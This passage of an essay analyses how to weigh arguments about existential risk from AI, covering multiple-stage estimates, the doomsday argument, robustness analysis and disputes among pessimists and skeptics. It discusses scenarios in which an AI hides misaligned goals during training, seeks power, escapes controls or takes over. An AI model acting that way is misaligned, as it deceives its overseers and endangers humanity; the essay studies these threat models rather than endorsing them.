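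Their case is better on shared causes. They say at first that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but later grant that machines in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. Someone who supposes that alignment has failed should therefore often have less confidence in oversight. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much this can matter. If ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than relying on a single technique with a 1% chance of failing.

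### Four optimists who back different stories

Suppose four optimists each give a different story a 90% probability and each of the other three stories 10%. Each optimist puts the chance of destruction at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 7.3%. If a listener averages their answers story by story, every story gets 30%, and the chance of destruction becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, which is more than three times any optimist's own estimate.

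As when a listener pools probabilities for separate premises, the higher figure comes from trusting everyone equally even after some of them have turned out to be wrong. A listener who instead shifts trust toward the optimists who expected those failures stays at 7.3%, but has to become steadily more hopeful about the stories that remain:

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed | Equal trust throughout | Trust shifts after each failure |
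|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 30% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau | 30% | 36% |
| Alignment | 30% | 46% |
| Oversight | 30% | 70% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 24% | 7.3% |

By the last step, powerful machines exist and want to destroy humanity. The listener is 70% confident that people will stop them, because the oversight optimist expected the other three stories to fail and was right each time. That is a good reason if someone who was right about scientific barriers, bans and machine goals is more likely to be right about control. But the three failures could share a cause, such as AI advancing faster than institutions can react, that would also make oversight less likely to work. If oversight then had a 10% chance of working and the other three stories each still had a 30% chance of being right, the risk would be 31%.

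A single story can greatly change the estimate of risk. If the pessimist in the earlier table raises only the chance of alignment, from 10% to 90%, their estimate of the risk falls from 66% to 7.3%. The journal that published the paper also published a defense of this story, Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025). *Defending Alignment* argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown such high confidence in alignment to be unreasonable, though it doesn't argue that 90% is the right figure.

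Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because people will build AI workers that promote some humans' interests over others'. Svarc replies that nation-states do this too, and that doing so isn't enough to show that they will destroy humanity. A father may want some power to care for his children without always wanting more. Svarc argues that to threaten the alignment story, the paper would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc also objects that the paper cites a list of AI failures to cast doubt on training with human feedback, when half of the examples are older than that technique.

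In their response, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that nation-states do pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years. Deterrence is a real weakness in Svarc's analogy, since states have always faced other states of similar strength. The longer time frame helps only arguments that also cover thousands of years, so it does little for Carlsmith's, which ends in 2070.

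### The multiple-stage fallacy

Svarc says that anyone could negate the four survival stories to get a list of "doom stories". The way someone divides up a question can affect the estimate they give, even though the chance that every survival story fails is always 100% minus the chance that at least one succeeds.

Yudkowsky gives an example from politics in *the multiple stage fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

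Yudkowsky blames three errors for such results. People don't fully imagine having learned that the earlier stages happened, they avoid very high probabilities, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith warned about the first two. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. It grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start, and says the mistake was in the probabilities for the later stages.

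Silver gave six requirements middling probabilities and concluded that the nomination was unlikely. Hanania reasons in the opposite direction, giving eight objections modest probabilities and concluding that survival is likely. Both results depend heavily on how many items are listed.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies can be revived an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman defended the method, saying that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest, and that he would like to see more cases of how well the method works before anyone calls it a fallacy. His request is fair, since one famous miss is little evidence of a method's usual accuracy. The multiplication is valid, so anyone who alleges the fallacy still has to say which stage is unnecessary or which probability is too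 low.

### Which side needs everything to go right

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people try to look reasonably uncertain, he writes, each step ends up near 50%. A six-step argument then gives 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and a three-step version gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Soares's own estimates also vary with the number of steps, though less, multiplying to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

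Carlsmith had also phrased the argument positively, as a list of ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe. Soares thinks this doesn't help, because only one item on such a list has to come true. Giving each of six items a 50% chance would put survival at 63 in 64. He proposes treating survival as the claim with many requirements. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone who gave these requirements probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone who accepted them along with Carlsmith's 5% risk would have 72.5% left for futures that neither list covers.

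Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three were missing. If it had a 30% chance in those cases, the total chance of survival would be 46%, about twice Soares's figure. He also argues that some claims do have many parts, such as the prediction that a shark will eat someone during a lightning strike just after they win the lottery. A good argument should contain exactly as many steps as the subject requires. He thinks the case for AI risk needs at least two or three: powerful AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He accepts that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe but doubts that these account for more than half of the risk.

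In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares lists more requirements for survival, including a leading organization with a workable plan and enough time, researchers who foresee every lethal problem, and managers who can tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the risk above 90%. He grants that these requirements are correlated and that some can substitute for others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. Adding requirements can't lower it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This concession makes the list much less important to his argument, because most of the 90% then depends on a single judgment about how competent people will be.

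The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* applies the same criticism to the pessimists. One speaker says that two dozen things will change once AI becomes stronger than humans, and that people won't get all of them right on the first try. If each independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all 24 do is only 29%. The other speaker answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out AI that makes good pictures, since it had to get hands, birds, colors and composition right. Those tasks weren't independent, and the picture generators exist. The example shows that a long list of requirements can make success look less likely than it is, though developers of picture generators could fail many times and try again.

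Some forecasters share Soares's worry for a different reason. Readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would take over, but lasting safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that would. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten would avoid it is only 35%.

Others answer that a careful breakdown can give a low number either because the method is biased or because catastrophe really does require several things to happen. A listener should give some weight to both explanations and not treat the fallacy as a refutation. For example, someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that Carlsmith's 5% is about right, and a 25% chance that Soares's 77% is, should put the risk at 23%.

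## Agreeing that an argument fails but not where

Hanania's calculation requires a skeptic to list objections and give each a probability. Many people skip this step. They are sure the case for AI risk fails, but they can't say where, or they give one reason and would readily swap it for another. This can be reasonable, because a person can discover that an argument is faulty without finding the fault.

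### Zeno's tortoise and Moore's pencil

The Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start. Each time Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, and this repeats forever. Anyone who has watched a race knows that the argument fails, but philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about why. Aristotle's answer and the usual modern one both allow Achilles to win, but they disagree about whether a stretch of ground actually contains infinitely many parts. Aristotle denied that it does. The modern answer accepts that it does and adds up the lengths of the parts. If Achilles runs ten times as fast as the tortoise and starts 100 meters behind, he catches it after 100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … meters, or about 111 meters.

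In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the greatest conceivable being, that a being that exists is greater than one that is only imagined, and that God therefore exists. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the greatest conceivable island. If the comparison is fair, Anselm's argument fails, but we can't tell from it which step is wrong. Katja Grace makes a similar comparison about AI risk. She argues that corporations are also more capable than any one person and have their own goals, yet they haven't taken over the world. A defender of the AI risk argument can answer that corporations are made up of people, who limit how fast a corporation can think and what it is willing to do.

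The philosopher G. E. Moore turned this kind of reasoning into a general reply to skeptics about knowledge. Two of David Hume's principles seemed to imply that nobody can know that material objects exist. Moore answered that he did know the pencil in front of him existed, and that he couldn't know this if Hume's principles were true, so one or both had to be false. He was more certain that the pencil existed than that either principle was true, and he didn't need to decide which was false.

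Someone who makes Moore's move can still think each premise is probably true. Suppose they are 99% sure, on other grounds, that the conclusion of a valid six-premise argument is false. If they think that exactly one premise would then be false, and have no idea which, they can give each premise a probability of 83.5%.

In Carlsmith's version of the AI argument, however, readers judge each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so this person has to doubt each premise more than the one before. They give the sixth only about a 6% chance of being true, because if the first five are true, any fault must be in the sixth. Few people could be 94% sure that humanity's permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe. Anyone less sure has to put more of their doubt on the earlier premises, which means saying something about where the argument fails.

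Moore's move is also only as strong as the separate evidence against the conclusion. Zeno's critics could see that motion happens by watching a race. Skeptics of AI risk can point out that past predictions of doom have failed and that humanity has survived every technology so far. This is a reason to start with a low probability, but it is weaker evidence, because nobody could have survived to observe human extinction and earlier technologies couldn't make plans.

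### The doomsday argument

The closest precedent for the disagreement about AI risk is the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in human history to estimate how long humanity will last. Nick Bostrom explains it with two urns in *The Doomsday Argument*. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the first urn and one in a million from the second, so the probability that it came from the first rises from 50% to 99.999%.

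The argument treats each person as a ball. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, by Bostrom's estimate. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the risks of war, disease and so on suggest a 5% chance of the smaller number. If you can regard yourself as a random member of all the humans who will ever live, your exact place in the order of births is a thousand times more probable if the total is small:

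new odds = 5/95 × 1,000 ≈ 53

The probability that humanity will end at 200 billion people therefore rises from 5% to about 98%. The argument shows only that an early end is more likely than people thought, so someone who began with a low enough probability could still expect a long future.

Most people who hear the Doomsday Argument think at first that something must be wrong with it. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom estimates that he has met over a hundred objections, "many of them mutually inconsistent". Merging those that share a basic idea would still leave dozens. He adds that the objectors often seem extremely confident, at least until a defender of the argument replies.

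Two of these objections conflict over whether people may treat themselves as a random sample. According to one, they may not, because they know far more about themselves than their place in the order of births. Bostrom replies that a ball drawn at random is still a random sample after someone has read its number, or even examined its molecules under a microscope.

The other objection accepts the random sample and adds a correction. You are more likely to exist at all if many people will exist, so your existence favors the larger total by a thousand to one. This exactly cancels the shift toward doom and brings the probability back to 5%. The correction works only if there is a shift to cancel. Someone who denied the random sample but kept the correction would put the chance of the smaller total at about 0.005%.

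Bostrom rejects the correction because of what it implies in other cases. Suppose physicists have two theories left, and one implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. A philosopher who accepted the correction could tell them to cancel the experiment that would decide between the theories, since the one with more observers would already be about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom grants that the objection could carry some weight if the doomsday argument were unacceptable enough and nobody had another coherent way to avoid it. That reasoning is close to Moore's move, but Bostrom thinks he has another way to avoid the doomsday argument.

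The other objections he examines are no stronger. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver imagined a population of 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be at most twice the number born so far. Korb and Oliver consider the result a lousy record, since only 501 of the predictions are right. Bostrom answers that they picked the least favorable bet a believer would accept. If each person had predicted at most three times the number so far, 667 would have been right. Korb and Oliver also argued that anyone can push the expected population up by considering larger possible totals. Bostrom points out that the same reasoning would have reassured people during the Cuban missile crisis. Even in Korb and Oliver's example, the doomsday argument cuts the expected total from 994 billion people to 562 billion.

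Bostrom rejects the objections he answers in *The Doomsday Argument*, but he agrees with the critics who made them that the argument "ultimately fails". His own doubts are about which group people should regard themselves as a random sample from. Choosing all humans gives a different prediction from choosing only the humans who know who discovered the structure of DNA, and he thinks the choice is partly subjective.

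The precedent shows that an argument can be unsound even when many of the objections to it are bad and conflict with each other. It is weaker evidence that critics can collectively sense a fault, because Bostrom's verdict rests on his own diagnosis rather than theirs. The argument also still has distinguished supporters, so it isn't a settled case like Zeno's. And Bostrom suggests that there are a hundred objections because people find the argument so counterintuitive or threatening that they assume every criticism must be valid.

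### Stated reasons and real reasons

People who dislike a conclusion for the same reason may still deny different premises, so their objections can look like flaws that each critic discovered separately.

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who dismiss his views on superintelligence because he has no PhD. He doubts this is their real reason, since nobody raises it when he writes about human rationality. He thinks that if he had a PhD, they would tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. His other example is Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. Critics asked for technical details or told him to get a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and got the PhD, but Yudkowsky never heard of any of those critics changing their minds. These are anecdotes, and Yudkowsky has a stake in the first, but psychologists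 have found similar behavior in experiments.

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies. One suggested that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The studies used different methods, and for half of the participants the researchers switched which method went with which result. Participants tended to find more wrong with the method that had produced the unwelcome result, whichever method it was.

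A hidden reason for rejecting an argument can still be a good one. Yudkowsky's list of hidden sources of disagreement includes self-deception and emotional commitment, but also uncommon scientific knowledge, patterns learned from experience, and intuitions that are hard to put into words. Someone who has seen many bad arguments may recognize another before working out what is wrong with it. If asked why it fails, they may give a poor reason and then replace it.

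Refuting a critic's stated objection is a useful test of whether the critic relied on it, as long as the critic's other grounds are taken into account. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that an argument fails, with 60% on one objection and 30% on other faults, leaving 10% for the argument being sound. If someone refutes that objection, the critic's confidence that the argument fails should drop to 30/40, or 75%. If a second objection made up 20 of the other 30 points and was also refuted, it should drop to 50%. A critic who is still 90% sure after both refutations wasn't relying on either objection.

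Moore would pass this test even though his confidence would barely change. If he were 99.9% sure that an argument failed and put 60% on one objection, learning that the objection was wrong would lower his confidence only to about 99.8%. It is therefore reasonable for critics to stay confident if they have strong separate evidence against the conclusion. They should be able to say what that evidence is, even if they can't say which premise is false.

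Researchers could also ask people to judge each premise before telling them what it will be used to prove, or check whether they apply the same standard elsewhere. A critic who calls forecasts of powerful AI too speculative when the subject is extinction should doubt them just as much when the subject is curing cancer. Recent events have tested few critics this clearly. LeCun, for example, kept his verdict after narrowing his claim that AI only reproduces existing knowledge, but he had always had other objections.

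### Independent lies

Scientists sometimes treat agreement between conflicting sources as evidence for the conclusion they share. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended that when every available model is partly false, scientists study the same problem with several models that simplify nature in different ways but share a core biological assumption. If the models all give the same result, it probably comes from the core assumption and not from any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

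Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the average populations are

predators = r/a, prey = m/(ab)

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how quickly predators catch prey and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so there are fewer predators and, surprisingly, more prey. Two more realistic models, one that limits the prey's numbers and another that also limits how much each predator can eat, agree that prey become more numerous relative to predators.

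Other results are fragile. According to a standard equation for population growth, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average, but Levins notes that adding a term for outside predators can reverse this.

The verdict of the three imagined AI critics resembles the fragile result. Each critic would have to accept the argument after changing their mind about a single premise, but by Levins's method a verdict is robust only if it holds under such changes.

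Some real skeptics expect people to learn from small failures before large ones happen. LeCun expects progress to be gradual, Collier expects it to be continuous, and several of Carlsmith's reviewers expect warnings and feedback that would let people correct their mistakes. These critics disagree about how hard alignment is, but their shared expectation makes their agreement a better candidate for robustness than agreement among critics who share only a conclusion.

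Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993. As Weisberg summarizes their argument, scientists either know that all their models are false, know that at least one is true, or don't know whether any is. Agreement among the models guarantees a true result only if at least one of them is true, and Orzack and Sober thought that otherwise it provides no evidence. By the same reasoning, skeptics' agreement that the AI argument fails guarantees that it does only if at least one of them has found a real fault, which defenders of the argument dispute.

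Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, stood by the claim that a conclusion is more reliable if several models support it, but added that observation still matters in choosing the core assumption and testing what follows from it. Weisberg takes a middle position, that robustness analysis identifies claims of the form "if this structure is present, then, other things being equal, this result follows", but doesn't confirm anything by itself. Scientists then need separate evidence that the structure is present. The skeptics' claim of this form would be that if AI progress is gradual and failures appear early, people will be able to correct them. Even if many critics agree on this, their agreement doesn't show that progress will be gradual.

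Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement between models differs from agreement between instruments. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. The person's weight causes the readings, and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. A model's result has no such causal link to the thing it describes. A future catastrophe, or its absence, can't cause critics' opinions either, but a fault in an argument can cause a careful reader to reject it. The critics' agreement is therefore better evidence about the argument than about whether humanity will survive.

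### Which other explanations skeptics rule out

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that sources don't have to be independent for their agreement to count. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles moving in a sample of pollen in water. The cause might have been peculiar to that kind of pollen, so he tried other plants. It might have been a force found only in living things, so he tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and saw the same movement. The experiments were very similar, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. After many more experiments, physicists concluded that molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

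In Schupbach's account, a new result adds support if it meets these conditions:

- The favored explanation and a rival both explain the results so far.
- The two explanations compete, so that accepting one leaves no reason to accept the other.
- The favored explanation strongly predicts that a new test will give the same result, and the rival strongly predicts that it won't.
- The new test does give the same result.

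Skeptics of AI risk favor the explanation that capable people reject the argument because they notice a fault in it, and some skeptics' views do count against particular rival explanations. Marcus grants that superintelligence might come relatively soon and still isn't convinced, which is evidence against the idea that people reject the argument only because they underestimate AI. Thorstad assessed all six premises and still put the risk near zero, so ignorance of the argument doesn't explain his view. Some of the optimists on the Lex Fridman podcast take other existential threats seriously and expect AI to remove them. This suggests that they aren't simply refusing to think about extinction, although their hope for AI could itself be a motive for rejecting the argument.

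This falls short of what Brown did because he changed one thing at a time, whereas these critics differ in many ways, and a different bias could explain each verdict. A general dislike of strange conclusions is especially hard to rule out. The best evidence against it would come from critics who have accepted equally strange arguments elsewhere, or who would gain something if this one were sound.

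Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that models with incompatible assumptions can't meet Schupbach's conditions. The truth of their result can explain why the models agree only if they are all adequate and not just lucky. If the incompatible assumptions matter, at most one of the models can be adequate. If they don't matter, the models were bound to agree, so no rival explanation predicts that they would differ. This argument applies directly to critics whose objections contradict each other, but not to crossed objections, because those can both be right.

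Harris thinks such agreement can still be evidence, and uses two imaginary murder inquiries to show when. In the first, a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw the murder and that the others can only guess. With ten people and four equally likely suspects, if the first five people questioned all name the same suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 25% to 62.5%. If the first nine do so, it rises to 92.5%. At most one of them is right for a good reason, but each new answer makes it more likely that the detective has heard from the witness. In the second inquiry, either everyone in the room saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing from any answer after the first.

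Only people who reject an AI risk argument count as skeptics of it, so they were bound to agree that it fails. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that any of them has found a real fault.

Finding out whether different lines of reasoning lead to the same verdict on an argument requires including everyone who examined it. Carlsmith's reviewers are a small group who all examined the same argument, and their estimates of catastrophe ranged from almost no risk to more likely than not.

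## When the proponents contradict one another

People who consider AI an existential risk also disagree with one another, and some critics hold this against them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites people who work on AI safety, so they respond to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

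Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly behavior reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since generosity and a plot to poison everyone would look alike. But people trust the coworker partly because they have known many other humans, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines.

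They also doubt that people will get only one try at aligning superintelligence. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them.

### Replies to the complaint

The claim that no standard argument exists is exaggerated. Carlsmith had set out his six premises four years earlier, and Grace had outlined a "basic case", drawn from many conversations with people in the field, before listing its gaps. Dung defends a similar case with four premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, though he agrees that warnings about AI usually came without systematic arguments. Critics can therefore choose among several arguments, and refuting one does not refute the others.

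In a forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one commenter said that critics should draw on several texts and answer the best version of the argument, as academics do. This commenter thought the book didn't need its claim that AI will have "alien" preferences, because a superintelligence that pursued anything short of what people collectively want would be disastrous. Another commenter replied that dropping the claim produces a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't make. Both have a point, because the new argument may support the same conclusion, but it doesn't show that the original one works.

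*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, another forum reply, reports that Barnett and Erdil suspect motivated reasoning because people in AI safety reach the same conclusion in so many ways. Erdil contrasts them with economists, who mostly give the same few reasons for opposing tariffs. The reply objects that economists have vast amounts of data on tariffs. It instead compares people in AI safety to researchers who expected human-level AI soon but disagreed about whether it would come from game-playing systems, a new programming language or larger networks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, got the date roughly right in 2009 without foreseeing the method. This example is as selective as the tariff one, since prominent researchers in the 1960s also expected human-level machines soon and were wrong.

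### The genius that makes paperclips

The investor Marc Andreessen accuses the pessimists of contradicting themselves. He is criticizing a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023), he says that believers have to imagine a machine clever enough to escape every control, yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips".

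A contradiction inside one argument would be more damaging than a conflict between two pessimists. An argument whose premises can't all be true is unsound whatever the facts about AI are. When two pessimists' premises conflict, at least one of them is mistaken, but the other's argument may still be sound.

Andreessen hasn't found a contradiction, though. The orthogonality thesis allows for a very intelligent machine with senseless goals, and to rule it out he needs the further premise that anything so intelligent would also choose sensible goals. He points out that chatbots are good at moral reasoning, but a system can reason well about morality without caring about it. His premise may still be true, in which case the pessimists are wrong about machines but haven't contradicted themselves.

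The interviewer asked whether Andreessen, too, was combining superintelligence with a strange deficiency, in his case a lack of any will or drive. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his firm a16z, Andreessen writes that AI "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive. He seems to believe both that machines will have no goals and that a superintelligent machine would have better goals than making paperclips. The two claims are compatible if the second is only about what would happen if machines did have goals, and pessimists deserve an equally charitable reading.

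### Sudden or gradual, impossible or neglected

Some conflicts between pessimists are real. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before and the time after AI becomes able to kill everyone, and say that alignment methods tested only on the weaker systems must work on the stronger ones on the first try. Other pessimists expect people to give up control in small steps, as companies and governments replace staff with AI because each replacement is profitable.

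Proponents who expect a sudden takeover accept Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, while those who expect a gradual loss of control rely mainly on Incentives. The second group also expects permanent disempowerment, but they can reject Power-Seeking, because machines don't have to seize power that people hand to them. Their argument then reaches Carlsmith's conclusion in a way that his six premises don't cover.

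A commenter on *The Problem*, a forum post about the dangers of superintelligence, objects that the post assumes very rapid progress and so skips important steps, which makes its arguments "(kind of) invalid". Yudkowsky and Soares don't think speed matters so much. They compare AI to dragons that someone hopes to enslave. Once the dragons mature, they will roast that person, whether they grew up quickly or slowly.

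The second conflict is about why alignment would fail. Some pessimists argue on theoretical grounds that nobody could ever align a machine much smarter than people, which is an extreme form of Alignment Difficulty. Others stress Incentives and think companies could align such a machine but won't, because they are competing for profit. This second group may reject Alignment Difficulty, since a safe design that companies skip to save money need not be much harder to build than an unsafe one. Both groups expect Power-Seeking, but they can't both be right about whether a solution exists. The first has reason to want a permanent ban, while the second might be satisfied with strict regulation.

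Many pessimists take neither side. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on their book's website, that people could learn to build superintelligence safely if they took much longer. Dung uses commercial incentives to explain why someone will build dangerous AI, and technical difficulty to explain why that AI will be hard to make safe. In these milder forms, the two explanations support each other.

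Pessimists also disagree about what would happen after a takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a large share of humanity would die but considers extinction unlikely, which contradicts the claim that everyone would die. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes if people permanently lose control of their future. But the disagreement makes estimates hard to compare. *Varieties of Doom* reports that its writer sometimes gave a 12% probability of doom in private, but warns that the word seems to cover several different concepts.

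### One sound argument is enough

One false premise is enough to defeat a conjunctive argument. But anyone who denies that AI will cause an existential catastrophe must hold that every argument to the contrary fails, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. This includes the arguments from sudden takeover and from gradual loss of control, as well as any that nobody has thought of yet.

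Two pessimists with contradictory arguments can't both be right, but catastrophe follows if either one is. Skeptics attacking a single argument are in the same position, because only one of their objections has to be right for the argument to fail. A listener who excuses disagreement in one camp for this reason should excuse it in the other.

Refuting every known argument for AI risk would not show that humanity is safe. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* calls the arguments on both sides bad, including the book's comparison with evolution, but accepts the pessimists' conclusion as likely true. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. It classes every argument its writer knows as bad or weak, starts from a very low probability of doom, and counts all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. That would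 move a reader who started at 1% to 2%, and one who started at 50% to 67%. When the arguments are given so little weight, the result depends mostly on the starting probability.

A single objection can sometimes answer several arguments. Carlsmith, Dung, and Yudkowsky and Soares all rely on the premise that people can build extremely powerful AI, so a permanent technical plateau would defeat all their arguments. Other objections apply to fewer arguments. Barnett and colleagues' claim that people can fix problems as they appear directly challenges the argument from sudden takeover. It is less effective against the argument from gradual loss of control, because each step might look like an improvement, with no obvious problem to fix.

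### Adding up rival routes

Suppose a listener assigns a 20% chance to catastrophe through sudden takeover and 20% to catastrophe through gradual loss of control. If the two can't both happen, the total risk is 40%. A gradual loss of control could also lead to a takeover, but the listener can avoid counting that case twice by calling a catastrophe gradual only if no takeover occurs. *What are the odds?* (2025) defends the same kind of definition for survival stories.

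Taking the probability of each route from the person who believes in it most would be a mistake. Suppose one proponent gives sudden takeover 40% and gradual loss 2%, and another gives the reverse. Adding the two high figures gives a risk of 80%, although both proponents put the total at 42%. Averaging their complete views gives 21% for each route, or 42% altogether.

The effect of their criticisms depends on the evidence they bring. The table shows three separate cases, all starting from the listener who gives each route 20%.

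| What the listener learns | Sudden | Gradual | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Each proponent has evidence that halves the weight of the other's route | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Sudden takeover is impossible | 0% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| People are already handing over control, which is three times as likely if the gradual route is real | 14% | 43% | 43% | 57% |

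In the second row, the proponents' criticisms make both routes to catastrophe less likely, and so make safety more likely. In the last row, the argument from the believer in gradual loss again makes sudden takeover less likely, but the total risk rises because the evidence favors gradual loss over both safety and sudden takeover. A listener therefore has to distinguish the claim that one catastrophe won't happen from the claim that another will happen instead.

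The third row can also be used to test for motivated reasoning, like the test for skeptics whose objections have been refuted. A pessimist with these probabilities who became convinced that sudden takeover was impossible should lower their estimate of total risk from 40% to 25%. *Against doom and pause AI* summarizes an essay by the blogger 1a3orn as arguing that people believe in doom because the idea is catchy, not because of any particular argument. The summary adds that pessimists don't seem to have changed their opinions as AI has changed.

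In the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had twice sharply changed the mission of his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He did so in 2001, when he realized that alignment might be necessary, and again in the early 2020s, when he concluded that technical work on it wouldn't finish in time. Both times, he had become more worried, so these changes of mind don't show how he would respond to reassuring evidence.

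### Whether pessimists are more united

According to a saying on AI safety forums, everyone who is hopeful has their own reason for hope, which suggests that pessimists share a single reason for despair. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* does find that the pessimists have a scenario in common: people build a superintelligence that pursues goals, its goals differ from what people want, it hides them during training, and it acts on them after deployment, with terrible results.

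The same post describes researchers who don't fit this pattern well. Alex Turner rejects some of the concepts behind Yudkowsky's version, and Steve Byrnes expects the main danger to come from future designs, not language models. People who expect a gradual loss of control don't need the step about hidden goals. One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggested asking how far each argument would raise a person's estimate of the risk on its own.

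How united a group looks depends partly on how broadly its views are described. The post that finds a common thread among pessimists also finds one among skeptics, who expect people to develop superintelligence step by step and make it safe as they have made other technologies safe. Each side has one argument at this level of generality, but many when the premises are examined closely.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect more agreement among pessimists. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, and a skeptic could answer all of them by saying that the outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful is steering toward it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly specific.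 If they are right, each optimist needs a particular story, and pessimists can answer every one the same way.

But optimists would also have different reasons for hope if survival were easy, because many safeguards could work and each optimist might notice a different one. The whale example also allows for outcomes that powerful forces are trying to bring about, and AI developers are trying to build systems that serve people. Belrose and Pope disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether the developers can succeed, and counting the reasons on each side won't settle that.
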